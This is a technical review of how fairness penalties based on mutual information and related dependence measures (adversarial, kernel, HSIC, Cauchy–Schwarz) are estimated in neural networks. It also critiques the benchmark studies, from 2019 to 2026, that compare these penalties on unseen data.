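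Some other figures are odd too. MIFair's mutual information did not fall at half the maximum η, although the total deviation nearly halved. The kernel penalty's mutual information of 0.32 can't describe the same decisions as its total deviation of 0.021, because mutual information must be far smaller if no group's rate is more than 2.1 points from the overall rate. Either the 0.32 is a misprint, or one column measures scores and the other decisions.

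*On the relation between accuracy and fairness in binary classification* (Žliobaitė, 2015) explains that accuracy and measured discrimination change with the share of people who get favourable decisions, even for naive rules, so a comparison of methods must take that share into account. Monnier and colleagues do not report it for either method, so readers cannot tell how much of MIFair's improvement at the highest η came from refusing more people, as happened with the original prejudice remover on the same data.

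## Measuring dependence inside neural networks, 2018 to 2026

The 2012 penalty requires every group's average score at each step of training. Monnier and colleagues could compute these averages exactly because they trained on all their Adult records at once. Developers usually train neural networks on minibatches, which are random samples of perhaps 32 to 512 records, and adjust the weights after each one. A minibatch gives only a rough estimate of the averages, and a group with 2% of the records has a 7.5% chance of being absent from a batch of 128.

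The 2012 method also assumes that S has a few values and that the prediction is a yes or a no, but age is continuous and a credit limit is an amount of money. Some researchers also wanted to remove S from a network's hidden representation, the list of numbers it computes on the way to its output. If the list has 50 entries, no two people are likely to share it, so dependence can't be measured by counting how often each list occurs with each value of S.

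Some of the estimators that researchers adopted show dependence where none exists, while others miss strong dependence.

### Average scores in a minibatch

The simplest approach is to apply the 2012 plug-in estimate to the people in the minibatch. Xu chose it in 2026, as did Monnier and colleagues, who add that each minibatch must be large and contain people from every group.

Small batches make this estimate too high. Suppose a model approves half of all men and half of all women, and a batch contains 16 of each. By chance, it approves 10 of these men and 6 of these women. The batch then has a mutual information of 0.032 nats, although the true value is zero. In the next batch the women may be ahead, but mutual information cannot be negative, so the two errors add up instead of cancelling. For independent variables, the average error is about

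(|S| − 1)(|Ŷ| − 1) / 2n nats

where |S| and |Ŷ| are the numbers of groups and possible decisions. Here that is 1/64, or 0.016 nats. The quadratic approximation gives the same figure. Each group's approval rate has a variance of 0.25/16, so the squared gap averages 1/32, and the mutual information is about half of that.

With eight groups and a batch of 128, the error is 0.027 nats, more than the dependence between sex and income in the Adult dataset. The error is 0.0001 nats in the single batch of 34,000 that Monnier and colleagues used. For equalized odds, Xu's formula multiplies the error by the number of true outcomes.

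The formula describes counted decisions. Averaging scores reduces the error, because scores usually vary less than decisions of 0 and 1. For a yes-or-no outcome with average score m, the error shrinks by the factor

variance of the scores / [m(1 − m)]

which reaches 1 only if every score is 0 or 1. If the scores average 0.25 with a standard deviation of 0.25, the factor is one third.

Training also minimises this error, which a network can reduce by moving all its scores towards their average. In small batches, the penalty therefore discourages confident scores as well as dependence on S. In Xu's occupation test, with 20 outcomes and nine groups, counting decisions would give an error of 0.59 nats even with all 2,576 people in one batch. Yet the strictest networks had a measured violation below 0.005, which suggests that their scores barely differed from one person to the next.

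Xu also divides the prediction loss and the penalty by the average size of their gradients before combining them. An ordinary penalty weakens as the dependence shrinks, but this one stays equally strong however little dependence remains. In a small batch, though, chance differences between the groups will account for more and more of its effect as the dependence shrinks.

### A second model that predicts S

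Another way to measure dependence is to train a classifier to predict S from the model's output. This classifier is called an adversary. Roh, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *FR-Train*, proved that

I(Ŷ;S) = H(S) + max Σ P(s) E[ln D_s(Ŷ) | S=s]

where D_s(ŷ) is the probability the adversary gives to group s after receiving output ŷ, and the maximum is over all possible adversaries. The sum is minus the adversary's prediction loss. An adversary that knows only the sizes of the groups has a loss of H(S), and the mutual information is the amount by which the output lets the best adversary reduce that loss.

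Training then becomes a contest over

prediction loss + η × [H(S) − adversary's loss]

The adversary changes its weights to increase this total, and the main model changes its own to decrease it. In practice, they take turns. Researchers had already used adversarial training for fairness, and the theorem let them interpret it in terms of mutual information. *FR-Train* adds a second adversary, which compares the training data with a small set of clean records to detect tampered labels.

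The equation holds only for the best possible adversary. Any other adversary gives a lower value, and the shortfall is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true group probabilities and the adversary's. In the example of two equal-sized groups from the discussion of actual independence, everyone in one group scores 0.4, and the other group is split evenly between 0.7 and 0.1. The exact score reveals a person's group, so the mutual information between score and group is ln 2, or 0.693 nats. If the adversary is a logistic regression on the score, its probabilities can only rise or fall steadily as the score increases. Both groups have the same average score, so the best fit gives everyone a 50% probability of being in either group. The measured dependence is then zero, and so is the main model's penalty.

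A model can lower an adversarial penalty either by discarding information about S or by encoding it in a form that the adversary cannot use, and the objective does not distinguish between the two.

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, trained networks on about 160,000 tweets to predict either the sentiment of a tweet's emoji or whether the tweet mentioned another user. An adversary tried to recover the race, gender or age of the tweet's author from the hidden representation. The race labels were estimates based on language and location. The data were balanced, so guessing would give 50% accuracy, and the adversaries ended close to that. Elazar and Goldberg then froze each network and trained a new classifier, with the same design as the adversary, on the same representations to test whether the attribute could still be recovered.

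| Task | Attribute | Recovery with ordinary training | Recovery after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mentions | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mentions | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mentions | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

For gender, adversarial training removed less than two points. On tweets that neither model had trained on, the new classifier recovered race from the sentiment network with 59.7% accuracy. A recovery rate of 63.1% could do real harm, because using the classifier's guesses as decisions would produce a parity gap of 26 points.

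Both classifiers had the same design, so capacity does not explain the difference. More likely, the new one did better because it learned from a fixed representation, while the adversary's kept changing. Gupta, Ferber and colleagues (2021) point out in *Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes via Contrastive Information Estimation* that most methods train the adversary for only one or a few steps at a time instead of finding the maximum. Elazar and Goldberg tried larger adversaries, heavier penalties and several adversaries at once. All helped somewhat, but none removed all the information, and with penalty weights above 5 the network no longer learned its main task.

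Gupta and colleagues found that even a newly trained classifier can miss information about S that remains in a representation. With some adversarial methods, such a classifier could not predict S. But after the researchers rescaled each entry of the representation to have the same spread, a common step before training a model, a classifier no more complex than the original adversary could predict S very easily.

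Variational estimators replace the adversary's predictions with a network g that rates how well an output and a value of S go together. The version in *Understanding Instance-Level Impact of Fairness Constraints* (2022) is

(1/n) Σᵢ ln { exp g(ŷᵢ,sᵢ) / [(1/n) Σₖ exp g(ŷᵢ,sₖ)] }

It compares each person's output and actual value of S with the same output paired with other people's values of S, so S can be continuous. *Learning Fair Classifiers via Min-Max F-divergence Regularization* (2023) extends the min-max training to the whole family of f-divergences. These methods also maximise a lower bound, so they underestimate the dependence when g is poorly trained. *InfoFair* (2021) adds a density-ratio estimate to the adversary's prediction, which in principle can account for the dependence that the bound misses. Without that estimate, the method reduces to ordinary adversarial training.

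Monnier and colleagues rejected adversarial and variational estimators as costly, unstable and prone to underestimation, and Xu used adversarial methods only for comparison. Such methods remain common elsewhere, and in late 2025 Zamani and colleagues still described them as the focus of later work on fair representations. *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (Paul, Ferrari and colleagues, 2026) predicts the age of mice from gene activity and uses an adversary to suppress information about attributes, such as tissue, that differ between data sets.

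### Smoothed decisions

An accurate estimate from average scores can still miss unequal decisions. Cho, Hwang and Suh (2020), in *A Fair Classifier Using Kernel Density Estimation*, dealt with this by making the threshold gradual. They estimate a group's rate of favourable decisions as

P̂(Ŷ=1 | s) = (1/n_s) Σ Φ((scoreᵢ − τ) / h)

where the sum runs over the n_s people in the group, τ is the threshold and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This amounts to replacing each score with a small bell curve of width h, called the bandwidth, and measuring how much of the curve lies above the threshold. With τ = 0.5 and h = 0.1, a score of 0.7 counts as 0.98 of an approval and a score of 0.4 counts as 0.16. The penalty adds up the differences between each group's rate and the overall rate, though one could equally put these rates into the formula for mutual information.

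For the groups with equal average scores, the estimated rates are 0.16 and 0.49. The penalty detects a gap that the 2012 formula misses, but estimates it as 33 points when it is really 50. With a bandwidth of h = 0.01, the estimate is almost exactly right, but a score affects the penalty only if it is within a few hundredths of the threshold. No one in this example is that close, so the slope is practically zero for everybody.

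Cho and colleagues say a rough choice of the bandwidth h is good enough. As evidence, they drew 10,000 numbers from a normal distribution centred on 0.5 and estimated the share above 0.5. The estimate changed only from 0.506 to 0.509 as h went from 0.1 to 0.001. But the test could not have revealed the problem, because that distribution is symmetric around the threshold, so smoothing moves as much weight up across it as down at any bandwidth.

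The method benefits from the score being a single number, because the sample needed for an accurate density estimate grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. This rules out using the method on a representation with 50 entries.

### Regression and continuous attributes

For a model that predicts an amount, counting fails because almost every output is different. Steinberg, Reid and colleagues (2020), in *Fast Fair Regression via Efficient Approximations of Mutual Information*, estimate the dependence with a classifier ρ that predicts S from the output:

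I(Ŷ;S) ≈ (1/n) Σ ln [ ρ(sᵢ | ŷᵢ) / P̂(sᵢ) ]

This formula is the same as the adversary's, where P̂(s) is the share of group s in the data. For equalized odds, the fraction becomes ρ(sᵢ | yᵢ,ŷᵢ) / ρ(sᵢ | yᵢ).

These methods avoid training the classifier and the main model against each other by fitting ρ with least squares, which has an exact solution. Each time the main model changes, a short matrix calculation gives the new best classifier of that form, so the classifier stays up to date. The computation grows in proportion to the number of records, whereas the penalties in *A Convex Framework for Fair Regression* compare pairs of people, so their computation grows with the square of that number.

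The classifier can still be too simple. Steinberg and colleagues predicted violent crime in 1,994 US communities, with S recording whether most residents were Black. A penalty that used a linear classifier performed badly, which they attribute to the classifier's limited capacity. Adding squares and products of the inputs fixed the problem. The linear version was mostly sufficient for predicting law students' grades. A squared term can separate the groups with equal average scores, since (score − 0.4)² is 0 for everyone in one group and 0.09 for everyone in the other.

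A continuous S, such as age measured exactly, is harder to handle because nearly everyone has a different value. Dividing ages into bands restores the groups, but Kong, Kim and Kim note in *Fair Representation Learning for Continuous Sensitive Attributes* (2025) that the right bands are not obvious and that the choice can change the results considerably. Kernel smoothing instead estimates the average score at age 40, for example, from everyone's scores, giving the most weight to people close to 40.

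One measure built this way, generalized demographic parity, is the average over S of

| E[score | S] − E[score] |

It works without bands, but it compares only average scores. At zero, it permits the same unequal decisions as the 2012 penalty.

### Alternatives to mutual information

Difficulties in estimating mutual information led some researchers to replace it with other measures of dependence.

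In 2019, Jérémie Mary and colleagues proposed the Hirschfeld–Gebelein–Rényi (HGR) maximal correlation as a fairness penalty:

HGR(Ŷ,S) = max E[f(Ŷ) g(S)]

HGR is the largest correlation between f(Ŷ) and g(S) over all functions f and g that give them mean 0 and variance 1. Ordinary correlation can miss a curved relationship, but HGR can detect one because it first transforms both variables to make their correlation as strong as possible. It runs from 0 to 1, is zero exactly when the variables are independent, and applies to continuous S without dividing it into bands. For two yes-or-no variables, it equals the absolute value of their ordinary correlation, which is 0.21 for sex and income in Adult. HGR is hard to compute because the maximum is over infinitely many functions, and Kong and colleagues say that no accurate way to estimate it for continuous S is known.

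Andrew Lowy and colleagues chose a measure that suits minibatches better, exponential Rényi mutual information:

Σ P(ŷ,s)² / [P(ŷ) P(s)] − 1

This is the *f-FERM* divergence that sums squared differences, under another name. It is always at least as large as both the mutual information in nats and the square of HGR, so reducing it limits both.

A plug-in estimate of this measure has the same upward error in small batches. Lowy and colleagues removed the error by rewriting the formula, in effect using the identity

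a²/b = max over t of (2ta − t²b)

with a = P(ŷ,s) and b = P(ŷ). Both are simple averages over people, so for any fixed t, random batches estimate the right-hand side correctly on average. P(s) comes from the full data set. Training adjusts the values of t upwards and the network's weights downwards. This is another contest, but the adversary has one number for each combination of outcome and group, and its problem has a single exact solution. Lowy and colleagues could therefore prove that training converges with batches of any size, even one person. It converges to a point where the slopes are zero, which need not be the best solution, and they compute P(ŷ,s) from average scores, so zero does not guarantee equal decisions.

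Other measures rely on a kernel, a function k(u,u′) that rates how similar two outputs are. The usual choice is exp(−(u − u′)² / 2σ²), which is 1 for identical outputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart. Let A be the average similarity between members of the first group, B the average within the second group, and C the average between members of different groups. If the two groups have the same distribution, all three are equal. The squared kernel mean difference, also called maximum mean discrepancy, is

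MMD² = A + B − 2C

Maximum mean discrepancy compares two distributions without an adversary or a density estimate. With a characteristic kernel, it is zero exactly when the distributions match. *Hierarchical VampPrior Variational Fair Auto-Encoder* (Botros and Tomczak, 2018) describes its use on hidden representations. Google's MinDiff, released in 2020, applies it to a model's scores, usually among people with the same true outcome, as one of the two conditions of equalized odds requires.

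The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) extends this to any kind of S. It asks whether people with similar outputs also tend to have similar values of S. From a batch, one makes a table K of the similarities between all pairs of outputs and a table L of the similarities between their values of S, centres the rows and columns of both, and computes

HSIC = (1/n²) Σᵢⱼ Kᵢⱼ Lᵢⱼ

With suitable kernels, an HSIC of zero means independence, even when S is continuous. If both kernels are linear, it means only that the covariance is zero. When there are two groups and the kernel on S is 1 for people in the same group and 0 otherwise, HSIC equals 2P(S=0)²P(S=1)² times MMD², so the two penalties differ only by a constant factor.

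A more recent proposal is the penalty in Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer*. For two groups whose outputs have densities p and q, the Cauchy–Schwarz divergence is

D(p,q) = −ln [ (∫pq)² / (∫p² ∫q²) ]

The Cauchy–Schwarz divergence between p and q is never negative, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and is zero only if p and q are the same. Its estimate, ln A + ln B − 2 ln C, uses the same three averages as MMD² but takes the logarithm of each. Unlike Kullback–Leibler divergence, it is symmetric and does not require dividing one density by another.

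Liu and colleagues prove that, for normal distributions, the Cauchy–Schwarz divergence never exceeds the Kullback–Leibler divergence in either direction. A low Kullback–Leibler divergence therefore guarantees a low Cauchy–Schwarz divergence, but not the reverse, so the result does not support their argument that the Cauchy–Schwarz divergence controls group differences in the same way while being tighter. They also count its weaker response to differences in spread as an advantage, which is not obviously right, because a difference in spread can by itself make decisions unequal. Suppose the log-odds are normally distributed with a mean of −1 in both groups, and a standard deviation of 1 in the first and 2 in the second. At a probability threshold of 0.5, 16% of the first group and 31% of the second get favourable decisions. The Cauchy–Schwarz divergence is 0.22, compared with 0.32 or 0.81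 for Kullback–Leibler, depending on the direction.

For all these measures except generalized demographic parity, a value of zero on the full distribution of outputs means independence. But training rarely reaches zero, and a small value means different things for different measures. The table compares the groups with equal average scores to a second pair of equal-sized groups. In the second pair, everyone in one group scores 0.499 and everyone in the other scores 0.501. The threshold is 0.5, σ is 0.2 and h is 0.1.

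| Measure | 0.4 against 0.7 and 0.1 | 0.499 against 0.501 |
|---|---|---|
| Actual parity gap | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Smoothed parity gap | 0.33 | 0.008 |
| Mutual information, average scores | 0 | 0.000002 |
| Exponential Rényi, average scores | 0 | 0.000004 |
| Mutual information, exact scores | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| HGR, exact scores | 1 | 1 |
| MMD² | 0.86 | 0.0001 |
| HSIC | 0.11 | 0.00001 |
| Cauchy–Schwarz divergence | 1.57 | 0.0001 |

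The kernel measures depend on how far apart the scores are relative to σ, so they easily detect the first difference but barely detect the second, although the second completely separates the groups' decisions. Mutual information and HGR depend only on whether the scores distinguish the groups, so rescaling doesn't change them. Sensitivity to scale may also explain Gupta and colleagues' result, because a representation can carry S in differences too small for an adversary to detect during training, and standard scaling enlarges those differences.

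### Outputs and representations

A penalty on a model's output constrains only that output. If another team trains a new model on the network's hidden representation U, the new decisions may depend on the sensitive attribute S even if the original ones did not. A penalty on U itself limits this dependence for any prediction Ŷ computed from U alone, because the data processing inequality gives I(Ŷ;S) ≤ I(U;S).

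Gupta and colleagues observe that this inequality concerns information and does not by itself limit the parity gap. They prove that I(U;S) also limits the gap of every later decision based on U. Pinsker's inequality gives a simple version:

parity gap ≤ √{ I(U;S) / [2 P(S=0) P(S=1)] }

With the Adult dataset's proportions of men and women, I(U;S) must be at most 0.0011 nats to guarantee a gap of no more than five percentage points. *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* (2018) shows that the success of an optimal adversary can also bound the gap of any later classifier, but an adversary trained in practice gives no such guarantee.

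The guarantee for later uses is narrower for equalized odds, because limiting I(U;S | Y) limits I(Ŷ;S | Y) only for the outcome Y that the developer chose. If a bank removes the dependence between U and S given loan repayment and then uses U to predict insurance claims, its error rates for claims may still differ between groups. *A Variational Approach to Privacy and Fairness* (2020) notes that its variational training minimises the demographic parity gap but cannot be said to minimise the equalized odds gap.

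Penalising U is also stricter than penalising the output, because it removes information about S that the output would never have used. This is the latent prejudice that Kamishima and colleagues chose not to remove. Some of that information may help predict Y.

To make the guarantee usable, one needs an estimate that is never too low. Gupta and colleagues compute U from the features X with added random noise, in which case

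I(U;S) = I(U;X) − I(U;X | S)

They use an upper bound for the first term and a lower bound for the second, so errors in either can only make the total too high. The upper bound measures how far U's distribution for each person is from a standard normal distribution. The lower bound comes from a network that tries to match each U to the X that produced it, among people in the same group. However, they found that doubling the second term worked better, and they doubled it by default in their experiments. The doubled version subtracts too much and is no longer an upper bound on I(U;S), so the theorem's guarantee does not apply to the models they trained with it.

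They also changed the reward for useful information from I(Y;U) to I(Y;U | S), the information U carries about Y that S does not already provide. If Y depends on S, rewarding I(Y;U) favors keeping information about S in U, while the penalty removes it. In their tests on Adult, the change reduced the parity gap with a much smaller loss of accuracy.

A mutual-information penalty on a representation can also target the wrong dependence. Botros and Tomczak penalise I(U;S | X), which is zero whenever the network computes U from X without using S as an input. A penalty of zero therefore rules out only direct prejudice, which deleting S already does. U can still reveal S through the other features without increasing the penalty.

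For continuous S, Kong and colleagues use kernel smoothing to compare the distribution of U at each value of S with its overall distribution, then average the differences over S. They prove that a small average limits the generalized demographic parity of every later model in a suitable class, such as models whose output changes gradually with U. The guarantee therefore suits a predicted credit limit better than a yes-or-no loan decision, which changes abruptly at a threshold.

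## What comparisons on unseen data found, 2019 to 2026

A penalty lowers the dependence measured in the training records, but a bank needs to treat future applicants equally. To simulate future applicants, researchers split a data set at random, train on one part, and measure accuracy and fairness on the other, the test set. In these tests, the prejudice remover usually narrowed the parity gap, and almost closed it on some large data sets. Studies disagree much more about how much it reduces accuracy and how it compares with other penalties. Some of the disagreement is due to chance, because a gap measured on a small group is very imprecise.

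### How precisely a test set measures the gap

Suppose a test set contains 100 women and 900 men, and a model would approve exactly a quarter of each group in the long run. In any one test set, the two rates will differ by chance. Over many such test sets, the standard deviation of the measured gap (its standard error) is

√[ p₀(1 − p₀)/n₀ + p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ ] = √(0.1875/100 + 0.1875/900) = 0.046

where p is a group's approval rate and n is the number of people in it. About one test set in 20 will therefore show a gap of nine points or more, although the model has none. Studies usually report the size of the gap without its direction, so repeating the test does not average the error away. The mean reported gap for this perfectly equal model would be 3.6 points.

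Almost all of the error comes from having only 100 women. With an unlimited number of men, the standard error would still be 4.3 points, and measuring the gap to within one point either way with 95% confidence would still take about 7,200 women.

Equal opportunity is harder to measure. In the Adult dataset, a sample of 100 women contains only about 11 with high incomes. If the model approves 60% of high-income women overall, the rate measured in the sample has a standard error of 15 percentage points.

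Because of sampling error, a developer who picks the model with the smallest test gap will also tend to overstate what the penalty achieved. Suppose a developer trains ten models with different penalty weights, and each has a true gap of five points. With a standard error of 4.6 points, each model has a 19% chance of showing a gap below two points. If the errors were independent, at least one of the ten would do so 88% of the time. The real figure is lower because errors on the same test set are correlated, but the smallest test gap will still tend to be too low. The usual remedy is to choose the weight on a separate validation set and use the test set once.

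### Random splits and tuning

In 2019, Sorelle Friedler and colleagues published an early comparison of fairness methods that included the original prejudice remover. They repeated each test with several random splits of the data and found that accuracy and fairness could change considerably from one split to the next. They concluded that fairness methods might be more brittle than people had thought.

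In *FairPrep*, Schelter, He and colleagues (2019) found several faults in that comparison's code. The code chose the settings of the fairness methods by their results on the test set, and it left the ordinary models, to which some of these methods were applied, at their default settings. It also did not put numerical features on a common scale, dropped every record with a missing value, and did not fix the random seeds, so nobody could reproduce the splits exactly.

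Schelter and colleagues used the German credit data, which describe 1,000 people, to test how much tuning mattered. They trained on 70% of the records, validated on 10% and tested on 20%, with 16 random seeds and 1,344 runs in all. The models were logistic regressions and decision trees, with settings either left at their defaults or chosen by five-fold cross-validation. In many cases, tuning raised accuracy and made the fairness results vary less between splits. They suggest that the variability in the earlier comparison may often have arisen because the models were not tuned.

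That explanation can only be partly right. The experiment combined the models with pre-processing and post-processing methods and did not include the prejudice remover. A test set of 200 people from these data also contains only about 62 women. If a model gives 80% of people a favourable decision, the standard error of the gap between women's and men's rates is six percentage points, however well the developer tuned the model.

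*FFB* (Han, Chi and colleagues, 2023), a later benchmark, can be used to check how much of the variation is sampling error. It trained ordinary neural networks without a penalty ten times on each of many data sets, with different splits and seeds. The table gives the mean parity gap and its standard deviation over the ten runs, in percentage points.

| Data and S | Records | Mean gap | Standard deviation |
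|---|---|---|---|
| German credit, sex | 1,000 | 7.4 | 4.4 |
| German credit, age | 1,000 | 12.2 | 6.0 |
| COMPAS, race | 6,172 | 16.8 | 3.5 |
| Adult, sex | 45,222 | 16.7 | 0.7 |
| Census income, sex | 195,665 | 9.1 | 0.3 |

Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of records. Scaling the 4.4 points for sex in the German data by this rule gives 0.65 points for Adult and 0.31 for the census data, very close to the variation observed in the networks. COMPAS varied about twice as much as predicted. Most of the variation between splits therefore seems to come from small test sets. Han and colleagues advise against comparing fairness methods on the German data, and also on several data sets where an ordinary network has hardly any gap to remove.

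Other choices can matter as much as tuning. On a data set of 118 firefighters seeking promotion, Schelter and colleagues found that logistic regression often had an accuracy below 50% on unscaled features, while decision trees were unaffected. Han and colleagues found that the accuracy reported for Adult differed by up to 17 points between earlier papers. Differences of that size can easily hide a drop of three or four points caused by a fairness penalty.

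### The penalty in neural networks

The same benchmark includes a neural-network version of the prejudice remover, which later studies reused. This version replaces the separate logistic regressions with a single network and keeps the mutual-information penalty. Han and colleagues compared it with a simple penalty on the gap in average scores, the Hilbert–Schmidt criterion (HSIC) and two adversarial methods. They ran 45,079 experiments in total on 14 data sets, including census records, photographs of faces and online comments.

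On most data sets, a larger penalty weight gave a smaller gap on the test records, both in decisions and in score distributions. The exception was one of the adversarial methods, whose results showed no clear relation to the weight. HSIC had the best overall balance of accuracy and fairness, although it did worse on photographs. The benchmark gives the prejudice remover's results only as points on graphs. Some of these graphs pool the data sets after dividing each result by that of an unpenalised network, so halving a gap of 17 points looks the same as halving a gap of two points.

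During training, the fairness measures fluctuated more between runs than accuracy did, at least on tables and photographs. A network's fairness gap can therefore depend on when training stops. Han and colleagues got steadier results by lowering the learning rate in stages and stopping once the steps were tiny.

For online comments, the conclusion can depend on the measure used. The networks predicted whether a comment was toxic, and changing the penalty weight had no visible effect on the parity gap, which is the difference between the groups' rates, but did change the ratio between them. This can happen if the overall share of comments flagged also changed. For example, rates of 40% and 32% have a gap of eight points and a ratio of 0.8, while rates of 80% and 72% have the same gap but a ratio of 0.9.

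*FAIRRET* (Buyl, Defrance and De Bie, 2023) used the benchmark's prejudice remover as a baseline for its own penalties. The data covered a Portuguese bank's marketing calls, Taiwanese credit-card clients, law school applicants and census incomes. The researchers held back a fifth of the records for testing, repeated this with different random splits, and tried a range of penalty weights. They chose the network's size and learning rate on a validation set, with no penalty applied. Each network then trained for 20 passes through the data before the penalty took effect, so that it had already learned something by then.

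One of their penalties measures how far each group's average score is from the overall average. Its gradient, like the prejudice remover's, pushes every score in a group by the same amount. For a second kind, the projection penalty, an optimiser first finds the scores closest to the network's current scores that satisfy the fairness criterion. Training then penalises the distance between the two sets of scores. This penalty pushes some scores in a group harder than others. For example, if a group's average has to come down, it lowers high scores more than low ones.

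At a given level of demographic parity, the projection penalty preserved more of the networks' ability to rank people than the prejudice remover did. The main test put the remover at a disadvantage because the benchmark's code handles only one sensitive attribute, while Buyl and colleagues measured fairness over several at once. The projection penalty still had the best trade-off when they repeated the test with a single attribute. They also report the remover's results on equal opportunity and two other criteria, but the remover is designed only for demographic parity, so poor results on those criteria do not show that it fails at its intended task.

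### A small parity gap and a larger opportunity gap

In December 2025, Liu and colleagues published a numerical comparison of the neural prejudice remover with their Cauchy–Schwarz penalty. They trained networks on ten random splits of each data set and chose the penalty weights by cross-validation on the training records. The table gives means on the test records, in percent or percentage points, without a penalty and with the prejudice remover (PR). The last two columns show the gap in equal opportunity, although the paper sometimes calls it equalized odds.

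| Data and S | Accuracy | Accuracy, PR | Parity gap | Parity gap, PR | Opportunity gap | Opportunity gap, PR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 85.6 | 81.8 | 16.5 | 0.7 | 8.4 | 12.5 |
| Adult, race | 84.4 | 82.1 | 13.5 | 1.5 | 9.3 | 0.9 |
| COMPAS, sex | 66.9 | 65.0 | 13.2 | 3.9 | 11.4 | 3.9 |
| COMPAS, race | 67.0 | 67.2 | 17.2 | 5.6 | 19.4 | 6.5 |
| Census income, sex | 82.0 | 80.0 | 10.3 | 0.4 | 2.1 | 4.5 |
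| Census income, race | 81.2 | 80.3 | 10.1 | 0.4 | 7.4 | 4.3 |
| Census travel time, sex | 66.2 | 62.7 | 8.3 | 0.8 | 5.1 | 1.1 |
| Census travel time, race | 66.4 | 64.3 | 9.3 | 1.6 | 6.2 | 1.2 |

The penalty removed between 68% and 97% of the parity gap on records not used in training. On the Adult and census income datasets, it left a smaller gap than any of the four other penalties in the comparison. On photographs of celebrities, where the task was to predict whether raters had found a face attractive, it reduced the gap between men and women from 52 points to 4. Accuracy on that task fell from 78% to about 66%, compared with 51% for always predicting the more common answer.

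The opportunity gap grew in two of the eight cases, both involving sex and income, and shrank in the other six. It can grow because the two criteria pull apart when the groups' true rates differ. A group's chance of a correct approval is

P(Ŷ=1 | Y=1) = approval rate × share of approvals that are correct / share with Y=1

In Adult, 30% of men and 11% of women have high incomes. If the network approves both sexes at the same rate, equal opportunity therefore holds only if its approvals of men are correct 2.7 times as often as its approvals of women. Suppose it approves 20% of each sex, and 75% of the approved men and 45% of the approved women have high incomes. It then approves 50% of the high-earning men and 82% of the high-earning women. The reported gap of 12.5 points has no sign, so it may well favour women, who were at a disadvantage before. Verwer and Calders had seen such a reversal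 when they used thresholds to equalise approval rates on the same data.

On Adult, the Cauchy–Schwarz penalty had an accuracy of 83.3%, with a parity gap of 2.4 points and an opportunity gap of 2.3. Both gaps can be that small, but this implies unequal errors of another kind. If a network approves half of the high earners of each sex, it correctly approves 15% of all men and 5.5% of all women. To bring the women's approval rate within 2.4 points of the men's, it must also approve at least 7.1% of all women by mistake, so more than half of the women it approves would have low incomes. Equalized odds would then fail badly even though equal opportunity nearly holds.

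### How firm the 2025 ranking is

Liu and colleagues conclude that their Cauchy–Schwarz penalty offers the best balance, and their graphs partly support this. On Adult, the prejudice remover's parity gap rose abruptly once its accuracy passed about 82%, while the gap under their penalty stayed low until about 85%. However, they tried 15 weights for their own penalty, from one millionth to 150, and eight for the prejudice remover, from 0.05 to 1. A wider search might have improved the prejudice remover's results.

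Some supplementary results also conflict with the main ones. The Cauchy–Schwarz penalty depends on a kernel width, and Liu and colleagues say they used a moderate value such as 10 in the main experiments. In a separate test of that width on Adult, the parity gap was 20.3 points, compared with 2.4 in the main results, and was larger than without any penalty. At a width of 1, this test gave an accuracy of 24.8%, while another test with the same kernel and width gave 84.7%. These conflicts weaken the ranking more than they weaken the evidence about the prejudice remover, because the remover's results do not depend on a kernel.

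The 24.8% accuracy equals the share of people in these records with high incomes, so a network that predicted a high income for everybody would have exactly the same accuracy. Liu and colleagues describe the network as nearly random and warn that its small gaps are misleading. The network still ranked people well, with an AUROC of 0.85, so the problem was where its scores lay relative to the threshold.

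The prejudice remover may have moved in the opposite direction and refused nearly everybody, as it did in the 2018 experiment. The paper reports that on Adult the lower group's approval rate was 89.6% of the higher group's, averaged over the runs. With a gap of 0.7 points, this ratio implies that the higher rate was about 7%. The accuracy of 81.8% also fits a network that approves 7% or 8% of people and is nearly always right about them. This estimate is rough, and confirming it would require a table of approval rates. For the Cauchy–Schwarz penalty, the same calculation gives an impossible approval rate of 108%, perhaps because the average mixes runs that favoured men with runs that favoured women.

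The unpenalised networks also varied more than sampling can explain. For sex in the census income data, the gap had a standard deviation of 4.7 points over the ten runs, while Han and colleagues had found 0.3 points in the same 195,665 records. A test set with a fifth of these records has a sampling error of about half a point, so the rest of the variation must come from training.

### Counting lost profit

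Accuracy treats a wrong approval and a wrong refusal as equally bad, but a lender would not. Suppose a loan earns 10% of its amount if the borrower repays and loses 50% if not. Lending is profitable on average only if 0.10p > 0.50(1 − p), where p is the probability of repayment, so p must exceed 83%. A threshold of 0.5 would approve loans that are expected to lose money. A fairness penalty that lowers accuracy by two points could reduce profit by a lot or very little, depending on which errors it adds.

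Kozodoi, Jacob and Lessmann (2021), in *Fairness in Credit Scoring*, compared fairness methods by profit on seven real credit datasets. They measured demographic parity, equalized odds and sufficiency, which requires approved applicants to be equally likely to repay in every group. They found that lenders could reduce discrimination to a reasonable level at a relatively low cost, and that methods which act during training balanced profit and fairness well. The latter finding applies to these methods as a class, which includes penalties such as the prejudice remover. They also found that a scoring model could approximately satisfy several criteria at once.

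They recommend equalized odds for lending because both kinds of error harm applicants. People who would have repaid lose an opportunity when a bank refuses them, and people who cannot repay end up in debt when it accepts them. But their measure of equalized odds does not always detect such harm. It is

½ | (FPR₁ − FPR₀) + (FNR₀ − FNR₁) |

where FPR is the share of defaulters whom the bank approves and FNR is the share of good borrowers whom it refuses. The differences can cancel before the absolute value applies. If a bank approves 20% of the defaulters in group 0 and 30% in group 1, and refuses 25% of the good borrowers in group 0 and 35% in group 1, the measure is zero. Yet group 1 suffers more of both errors. Conditional mutual information would be positive in this case.

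### Why the studies disagree

The name "prejudice remover" covers at least two different programs. AI Fairness 360 (AIF360), an open-source toolkit from IBM, runs a modified copy of the original code, which trains only logistic regression. Its default penalty weight is 1. In the inventors' experiment on Adult, a weight of 5 removed only a quarter of the gap, so the default should have very little effect. The neural version from the 2023 benchmark is new code with a different optimiser.

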